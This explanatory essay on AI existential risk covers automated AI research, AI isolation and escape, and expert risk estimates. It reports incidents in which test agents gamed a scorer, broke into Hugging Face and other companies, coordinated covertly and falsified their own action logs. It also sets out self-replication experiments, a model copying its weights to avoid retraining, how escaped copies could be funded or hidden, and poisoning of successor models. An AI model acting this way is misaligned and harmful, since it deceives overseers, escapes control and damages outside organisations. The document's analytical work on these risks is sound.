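At Anthropic, AI does most of the programming and people direct it. Research as a whole is less automated, since the company estimates that Claude led only about a quarter of it in August. No company has reported that an AI system designed and trained a leading model on its own. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

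The companies and their critics disagree about how much the remaining human work matters. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at this kind of work, so research could keep speeding up even if Claude never learned to choose good problems. Naam replies that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and Epoch's results support him. Even routine research requires someone to notice when a surprising result comes from a faulty experiment.

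OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. The company says it does not yet know how to go safely from there to full recursive self-improvement.

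## What internet access adds to the danger

An AI system could do all of a company's research and still run only on that company's computers, where the staff can switch it off. Internet access might change this by giving the system knowledge to learn from, ways of acting on the world, and a vast number of other computers where it could run copies of itself.

### Knowledge, action and copies

Language models get most of their knowledge from internet text during training. Disconnecting a trained model stops it from looking things up, but it still contains a great deal of information about people, software and AI companies. Training on text may not even be necessary for superhuman ability, since AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. But a system with no information about people would find it hard to deceive them. Knowledge alone isn't enough to cause loss of control,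 since GPT-2 learned from millions of web pages and couldn't have escaped its developers' control.

An agent with web access can send messages, buy things, hire people and attack other computers, which makes it easier for people to lose control of it. A system without web access could still act through people who follow its advice. Web access alone doesn't put an agent beyond human control, since many people use agents that browse the web and can stop them by closing the program.

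Copies on other people's computers come closest to being enough for people to lose control of a system, because the developer can't switch them off. But they aren't enough on their own. Many people already run models whose developers have published the weights, and each owner can delete their copy even though the developer can't recall it. People would lose control if copies spread faster than anyone could remove them, or if nobody could find them. Outside copies aren't necessary either, because people could lose the ability to correct a system that never left its developer's computers.

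### The debate about isolation

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined how an AI system with only an internet connection could start building machines. It would design proteins that assemble into tiny machines, order the ingredients from online laboratories, and pay, blackmail or fool someone into mixing them. The first machines would then build better ones. He guessed that this might take about a week.

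Yudkowsky was right that a system doesn't need a robot body if it can place orders and find people to carry out its instructions. The rest of the scenario requires designs that work almost at once, without months of failed experiments. AlphaFold has since become very good at predicting the shapes of proteins, but this hasn't led to self-building molecular machines.

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers considered the opposite policy, a "leakproof" singularity in which people would create AI systems inside a simulated world and let nothing out until they understood them. He recognized that a perfect seal would defeat the purpose, because people can't learn anything from a system unless some information gets out. Once they observe the system, it can influence them, so Chalmers also wanted to restrict what information goes in. A system that knows nothing about our world would have trouble manipulating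 anyone in it, though a very intelligent one might infer something about its makers from the design of the simulation.

Vinge had made a similar point about the "helpful advice" that a confined machine could give its keepers. In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to demonstrate the problem by playing a confined AI in text conversations with people who were sure they wouldn't release it. The first two agreed to let it out. He later lost two of three games played for higher stakes. He kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't judge what persuaded the people who gave in. The games are weak evidence about AI, but they show that some people overestimate their resistance to persuasion.

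Isolation can still reduce the danger a good deal. A system that can only print text has to get a person to act for it, and that person may refuse, ask a colleague or make a mistake. It also can't attack thousands of computers within a few hours.

Current practice is far from Chalmers's proposal. Developers train language models on text about human psychology, computer security and AI testing, then connect them to the web because an agent that can't read documentation or install software is much less useful. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions as well as look up information. Companies try to isolate models when they test dangerous abilities, but several of those attempts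 failed in 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, and OpenAI (2026) says the test environment gave the agents no direct internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest independent account of what happened next.

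Mistakes in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, some agents noticed traces of others in a shared service for installing software, and on 8 July they began using it as a message board. About 1,200 agents took part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents had also used the service to communicate in May, according to OpenAI's technical report, and had caused an outage in early July.

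Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they got those answers. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. Instead, they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

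This search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they looked for records of other ExploitGym runs. They had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the shared service. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login details left exposed online, and on 11 July the agents broke in. About 700 joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could run their own code on 41 of the company's production systems. The attack faded on 12 July after many of the agents' runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day.

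Small (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were looking online for answers to the test. METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Either way, they were trying to get a passing score. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the others on the board.

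Cooperation made the agents considerably more capable. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents for experiments likely to ruin those agents' own chances of passing, choosing ones that had little budget left. The group reached some milestones that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. It didn't find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

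Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale and apparently as a test. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, but the false records would also have misled a person who relied on them. METR couldn't rule out more extensive tampering.

The incident is strong evidence that current agents can escape a badly isolated test and attack a real company without being asked to, but much weaker evidence that they would try to escape human control permanently. The models kept running on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI later deactivated the internal model mainly involved. Still, an agent with no goal beyond passing a test did real damage, and OpenAI acknowledged that earlier warning signs could have prompted a faster response.

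METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. They didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents they were studying would have done something worse in other circumstances. One investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

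After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the review found three Claude models had broken into systems at three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The models treated real companies as part of the exercise. One model later noticed that it had reached an account unrelated to its task, and stopped.

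These models didn't have to get past a barrier, because people had failed to put one in place. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. Isolation therefore depends on every shared service and every contractor's settings, as well as on the person reading the model's output, who was the main focus of the older debate.

### Tests of self-replication

The agents at OpenAI acted on outside computers without moving the model there. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy must include the model's weights and the program that turns the model into an agent.

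AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, breaks self-replication into smaller tasks, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying compute from a cloud provider. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at simplified versions of getting money and compute, but struggled to install a copy and keep it running.

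RepliBench scores these skills separately, but a real system would have to use them in sequence without anyone stopping it. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told each agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working model there. The Claude and GPT models couldn't reach their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, a Chinese model with published weights. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

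| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy of Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The Claude models improved almost entirely at the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 got full control of the server in every run but rarely managed to transfer the model and get it working. Refusals also lowered some models' success rates. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only about 15% of all its runs.

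Small Qwen models copied themselves in the full sense. The best one succeeded in 33% of the runs where it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, it started on a machine in Canada and spread through servers in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next. The spread took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

The servers were much easier targets than most real ones. Each had a known type of flaw, no further defences and a chip suitable for running the model, and the instructions told the agent where to find each server. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle. Their experiment shows that models can complete every step under favourable conditions, but it gives little evidence of how far a copy would spread outside the laboratory.

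In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. The copies would have no central off switch, though their number might take days to double.

In Zhou and Freeman's main test, a model called GLM-5.2 directed the copying of a smaller model across eight simulated devices. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the smaller model was running on all eight at the end of four out of five trials. The devices accepted connections without a login, and GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server because it was too large for them. The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that this involved no hacking and no self-replication.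 On the strict definition of self-replication he is right, because GLM-5.2 never copied itself. The forecast depends on small models becoming as capable as GLM-5.2, which Zhou and Freeman expect by the end of 2026 if past progress continues.

None of these experiments tested whether a model would try to copy itself without being told to. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by late 2025. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When the model had an opportunity to copy its weights elsewhere, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without the documents.

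### What an escaped system would need

Someone has to pay for the chips and electricity that a copy runs on. The small Qwen model needs one data-centre chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,500 a month. An agent could perhaps earn that much or steal the computing time. A leading company's best model would be much harder to move, because the company keeps the weights secret and running it may take many expensive chips connected together.

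Each copy in the experiment by Air and colleagues took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become about 16 million in a day. But growth would slow long before then, because each new copy would need another vulnerable server with a suitable chip, and few servers on the internet have such a chip.

Household devices are far more numerous but very weak. Zhou and Freeman split one 26-billion-weight model across 15 television boxes, which together produced 0.39 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second. At that speed, a 500-token page takes more than 20 minutes. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports Zhou and Freeman's estimate that a network of two million hijacked devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The combined output would match only about 40 H100s, a common type of data-centre chip.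 Renting 40 H100s costs between $100 and $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give.

An escaped system with so little compute would struggle to improve itself. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so 40 of them would need about 80 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Household internet connections would slow the training further. The system could improve the program around its model or steal better models, but it couldn't keep up with a company that has large data centres.

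Defenders might also find the copy. Copying the larger Qwen model transfers about 119 gigabytes, and running it keeps chips unusually busy. But companies also move and run large models for legitimate reasons. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder, far longer than it takes to set up a copy. A small system that avoided attention might survive for a long time. One that used enough compute to be very dangerous would be easier to notice, unless it was much better at hiding than defenders were at finding it.

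Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems could form lasting networks outside their operators' computers. Current systems probably couldn't keep such a network going against determined opposition. That could change as small models improve, because each copy of a smaller model costs less and can run on more machines.

### The case that needs no internet

A system that stayed inside an AI company wouldn't have to steal chips or hide large file transfers. The company would give it compute, run as many copies as it needed, and ask it to help build its successor. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that each version of Claude might eventually build the next "without human involvement".

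Suppose a model grades the practice answers used to train the next model, and it slightly favours answers that hide mistakes. Training then makes the next model more likely to hide mistakes, and that model grades the answers for the one after it. The fault can pass from model to model even if no weights leave the developer's computers. This can happen without a plan, but a system could also do it deliberately to make its successors share its goals. Chan and colleagues call this "poisoning" the development of successors.

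Tom's Hardware quotes a similar warning from Anthropic's researchers that misalignment, which is rare in current models, might become "more frequent but less understood" until people can no longer control the systems. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people would know enough to spot a fault in the training data, and they would depend more on tests written by earlier models.

A company can also guard against this route by inspecting its training data, using unrelated models as graders and comparing each new model with an older one. It can stop the whole process if someone notices the problem and the company is willing to fall behind competitors. No experiment described here has shown a model passing a hidden goal through several generations of successors, so the evidence for this danger is much weaker than the evidence that agents can break out of a test.

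Disconnecting the research computers from the internet would do little to prevent it. If no one detected the fault, the company itself would eventually release the successor, run it on thousands of chips and connect it to the internet for its customers.

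## What existential risk means and how likely people think it is

An existential risk is a risk of harm that nobody could ever repair. Bostrom's 2013 definition, which Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

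Both definitions depend on whether the harm is permanent, rather than on how many people die. A disaster that killed a billion people wouldn't be existential if civilisation later recovered. An event could also be existential without killing anyone, if it ruled out every good future.

"Potential" is hard to define exactly. Suppose a dictator ruled the world forever but could choose at any time to set everyone free. If humanity's potential means the best future still possible, humanity would still have its potential, even if the dictator was very unlikely to give up power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers measuring potential by how good we should expect the future to be. But by that measure, learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith leaves the problem unsolved, as Ord did.

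Ord also counts any new kinds of moral agent that people create as part of "humanity", so it's unclear whether AI systems replacing people would be an existential catastrophe if those systems had good lives of their own. Kasirzadeh and most other writers on AI risk set this question aside and write about what happens to people.

### Extinction, loss of control and rule by a few

Newspapers often use "existential risk from AI" to mean extinction. AI systems could cause extinction deliberately, for example with weapons, or by using up the land, energy and water that people need to survive.

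People could also survive but permanently lose control over their future, perhaps living comfortably, like well-kept pets. If nobody intended this, Carlsmith puts the chance that it would be an existential catastrophe at 95%. He leaves the other 5% for the possibility that AI systems create a good future anyway, perhaps because all intelligent beings come to value the same things. He doubts that they would come to share values, since a program designed to lose at chess doesn't start playing to win as it gets more intelligent. He also thinks people might one day be right to share power with AI systems, but that they should choose this knowingly.

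In the remaining case, a few people rule permanently with the help of AI. Dictators today need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI could do all of these people's work. The AI systems wouldn't have to be misaligned, because they would be doing what their owners wanted. Making AI more obedient wouldn't prevent this and could make it easier. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk leaves out such cases.

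### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Most writing about AI catastrophe describes a sudden event, such as a superintelligence seizing power. Kasirzadeh calls this the "decisive" hypothesis and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. For example, years of AI-generated propaganda, cyberattacks and job losses might leave people with so little trust in governments and banks that an ordinary financial crisis would do permanent damage. On this view, people working to reduce today's harms from AI and people working to prevent extinction are partly working on the same problem.

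*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow route to existential catastrophe that doesn't require a collapse. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to workers.

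If AI did nearly all the work, this connection would break, even if no AI system planned it or turned against its owner. A company that kept people in charge of decisions would lose out to faster competitors that didn't. A government that got its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Voters could demand a share of the profits, but AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence elections and public opinion.

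Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power from an absolute one. In the relative case, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but gradually lose influence over what the economy produces. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both accounts and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a more serious problem for Kasirzadeh, because a society with failing institutions would probably struggle to keep making advanced chips. Kulveit and colleagues avoid this problem because they expect the economy to thrive. They give good reasons why human influence might shrink, but less reason to think the loss would be permanent, as it would have to be to count as existential.

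### The argument in five steps

The usual argument for a sudden catastrophe has five steps:

1. People build a superintelligence.
2. It pursues goals, which means that it makes plans and acts on them.
3. Those goals conflict with what people want.
4. It gains enough power to get its way when people try to stop it.
5. The result is permanent.

If any step is false, this particular argument fails. A superintelligence that only answered questions might never act on a plan of its own, and one with bad goals but no power could be switched off.

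MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes nearly the same argument and calls it very likely that a superintelligence would pursue goals and that those goals would be the wrong ones. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds the condition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in real use. A system that knew this could behave well while its developers were testing it and badly once it was in use.

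The argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, although Thorstad notes that slower progress would give people more time to react. Carlsmith's version doesn't even require superintelligence, only systems that beat the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy.

The other routes to catastrophe don't require all of the steps. When a few people use obedient AI to rule, the AI's goals match its owners' goals, so the third step isn't needed. In gradual disempowerment, no single system has to overpower anyone.

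### Carlsmith's calculation

In 2021 Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a probability to each premise of his version of the argument. The systems he had in mind make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and have the advanced abilities described above. He estimated each premise assuming all the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all the premises are true.

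| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
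| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise is roughly what six hurricanes like Katrina would cause, far less than the harm in the fifth. Carlsmith thought that even after such damage, the world might well get the problem under control.

He called the numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He would have given a higher figure for later dates, or if he had assumed that someone would build the systems.

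That assumption now makes a noticeable difference to the estimate. AI agents make plans and break into companies' computers, and the leading AI companies are trying to build more capable ones. Someone who thinks this proves the first two premises true but keeps Carlsmith's other numbers would put the risk at about 10%.

### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

Yudkowsky has argued that splitting a prediction into many steps and multiplying their probabilities tends to produce misleadingly low numbers. He calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Carlsmith discusses three ways this could happen.

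When people estimate the probability of a later premise, they may fail to imagine that the earlier ones are true. If the first four premises are true, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, even though companies and governments had strong reasons to prevent it. People in that world are probably worse at controlling AI than most of us would guess today, so anyone who judges the fifth premise with the present world in mind will probably underestimate its probability.

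The estimate can also depend on how many steps someone divides the argument into. If a cautious person never gives any step a probability above 80%, a five-step argument gets at most 33%, and a ten-step version of the same argument gets at most 11%.

A catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for such cases and described the product of his probabilities as a lower bound. His estimate covers only catastrophes from power-seeking AI, so the total risk from AI would be higher.

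But combining the steps can bias the answer upwards, because a vivid story makes it easy to forget how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, since he already knew the answer he had reached with six. He also gave two reasons he might be too worried. Very specific stories about the future are usually wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues, who were unusually concerned about it.

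Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason not to treat 5% as a careful upper estimate, but it doesn't establish the right number. A direct guess depends on the same judgements but leaves them unstated, so nobody can examine them. With Carlsmith's table, two people can at least see where they disagree.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, carried out the most widely quoted survey of AI researchers in autumn 2023, so it is already out of date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals in the previous year. When asked about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction,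 and the mean was 9%.

AI Impacts also asked 1,321 of these researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Because the question quoted above combines extinction with disempowerment, we can't tell from the answers how many researchers expect extinction.

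Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that this kind of question inflates the perceived risk. AI Impacts defends the survey in its *FAQ* and says that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are. Wording had a large effect on some of the other answers. The respondents gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task by 2047, but of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so most of this 69-year gap probably comes from how AI Impacts worded the questions.

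Grace and colleagues point out that AI researchers aren't experts in forecasting. The respondents thought AI would have an even chance of proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal within about 22 years. AI proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about three years after the survey. Many respondents were probably imagining a much slower arrival of powerful AI, though we can't infer from this whether they were too optimistic about extinction.

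The newest large survey has a very different emphasis. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and they think theirs is the largest such survey so far. Tech Brew (2025) puts the number at 4,260 and reports that the survey ran in summer 2024, before the first reasoning models. Of those surveyed, 54% said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are about equal, and only 9% said the risks are greater.

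The team also asked an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that existential threat isn't the main concern for most respondents.

This is consistent with the AI Impacts survey. Someone can worry most about disinformation, which is happening now, or expect AI to do more good than harm, and still think there is a 5% chance of extinction. In that survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The newer survey is better evidence of what researchers worry about, but it can't replace an estimate of the probability of extinction.

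Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that over half of the AI researchers in a later survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. People can want this for many reasons, so the result doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.

### Interviews about automated research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. The interviews focused on AI that builds AI. Twenty researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

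The most common concern, raised in 18 interviews, was that automated research would make every other risk from AI arrive faster. In 17 interviews, people feared that governments and researchers wouldn't keep up. Six people worried that whoever automated research first could gain lasting power, and one of them thought the winner might permanently control the future of AI.

People at the AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. A PhD student said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People at the companies said their managers encouraged such discussions. To explain the disagreement, company researchers said they had seen progress at first hand, while sceptics said companies had to impress their investors.

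Field and colleagues don't claim that 20 out of 25 represents a consensus. They invited 182 people, and those who agreed to spend up to an hour on the subject were probably more interested in it than those who didn't. Ten of the 25 came through personal recommendations or contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. The study is useful mainly for the reasons people gave. It also took place before the companies published most of their 2026 figures on automated research.

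### How much depends on whom you ask

A debate at Harvard shows how large these selection effects can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before the debate, the audience's mean answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI and existential risk. They also answered more than two years after the researchers, chose from ranges instead of giving an exact number, and were told to assume that AI development would go "unimpeded".

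Epoch AI describes another group, made up mostly of junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Three-quarters of them put the chance of outcomes like extinction above 10%, while 38% of researchers in the AI Impacts survey put it at 10% or more. Selection can also lower the numbers, for example if worried academics keep quiet to protect their reputations.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers to estimate the risk. Their answers aren't independent evidence, because the models learned from what people have written about the risk, and their developers then trained them further on how to answer.

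The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans surveyed saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Another poll that September, which CBS News published in *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

### What prominent people and organisations say

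MIRI takes one of the most pessimistic positions. It says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction", and it wants governments to prevent this.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the pioneers of neural networks. The statement doesn't give a probability, and someone could support the ban while thinking extinction unlikely, since even a small chance of it might be too much.

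Several warnings in 2026 came from inside the industry. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a July statement in which employees of those companies asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI down if necessary. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned, saying that the industry hadn't taken in the "civilizational stakes" of the AI race (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

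*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called AI an "alien mind" and wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules. OpenAI is still working towards an automated researcher, which can be consistent with Pachocki's view because pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to someone else, as Anthropic says of its own position. The Trump administration makes the same argument about countries, objecting that the US can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

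In November 2026 a group of public figures signed a statement against Anthropic's work on recursive self-improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, as saying that "most experts" believe people will lose control of AI systems that improve themselves autonomously. The surveys don't support that claim. Even in the interviews by Field and colleagues, most interviewees called automated research a severe risk, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it will end in disaster. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, a longstanding critic of the argument that AI will destroy humanity, so signing the statement doesn't show that someone expects extinction.

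Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known doubter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate as below 0.01% and computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's as 99.9%. It also warns that such lists are misleading because people define "doom" differently. The table therefore includes what each person was estimating. The wording for Bengio and Amodei comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Nanda. MIRI quotes Hinton, and the Future of Life Institute quotes Hubinger.

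| Person | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | AI leads to human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills everyone within ten years |
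| Joseph Carlsmith, 2022 | Over 10% | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 |

Hubinger's and Carlsmith's figures are both "over 10%", but Hubinger's is much more alarming because it covers only ten years and only extinction. Hinton has also said that he actually thinks the existential threat is more than 50%, but gives a lower figure partly because other people disagree with him. Such numbers also shouldn't be compared directly because one may be a person's own judgement while another allows for other people's views.

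### The premise that divides them

Most of these people expect AI far more capable than today's. Thorstad and Naam doubt that it will improve explosively, but a slower arrival would only delay the later steps. If it were certain that people can build dangerous systems, Carlsmith's total would rise only from about 5% to 8%.

The premises about misalignment and about humanity permanently losing power matter much more. Carlsmith gave each of them 40%. With his other numbers unchanged, raising both to 95% would make the overall probability 29%, and lowering both to 5% would make it less than 0.1%. Two people who agree about how quickly AI will advance can therefore still differ by a factor of several hundred in their estimates of the risk.

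People disagree most about misalignment, the third of the five steps. MIRI thinks current methods would very probably give a superintelligence the wrong goals. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence, so machines needn't have it. Pachocki and Amodei are in between. They think the danger is serious but that more time and better safety research could reduce it.

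Some of this disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Experts who know these ideas better tend to be more worried, but that doesn't show they are right, because people who already find the ideas convincing are more likely to study them.

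## Whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with ours

A superintelligence that pursued what people want could be enormously useful, but two ideas suggest that we can't count on it to do so. One is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. The other is that systems with very different goals would have reasons to do some of the same dangerous things. People usually discuss both ideas in the form Bostrom (2012) gave them in *The Superintelligent Will*. A "goal" in this debate is whatever result a system's behaviour steers towards, so a system can have one without having feelings.

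### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island, or about calculating more digits of pi. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to achieve a goal. The same route-planning software, for example, can find the fastest way to a hospital or to a bank that its user plans to rob.

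He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a system with an urgent goal of being stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is about what is possible. In a footnote, Bostrom says that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, which doesn't make any particular one easy to build. It doesn't make any of them likely either. A brilliant doctor could want to poison patients, but that possibility is no evidence that many do. Gallow adds in *Instrumental Divergence* that a system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want. The thesis therefore refutes the claim that a superintelligence would be kind simply because it was intelligent, but it is no evidence that a given system would be unkind.

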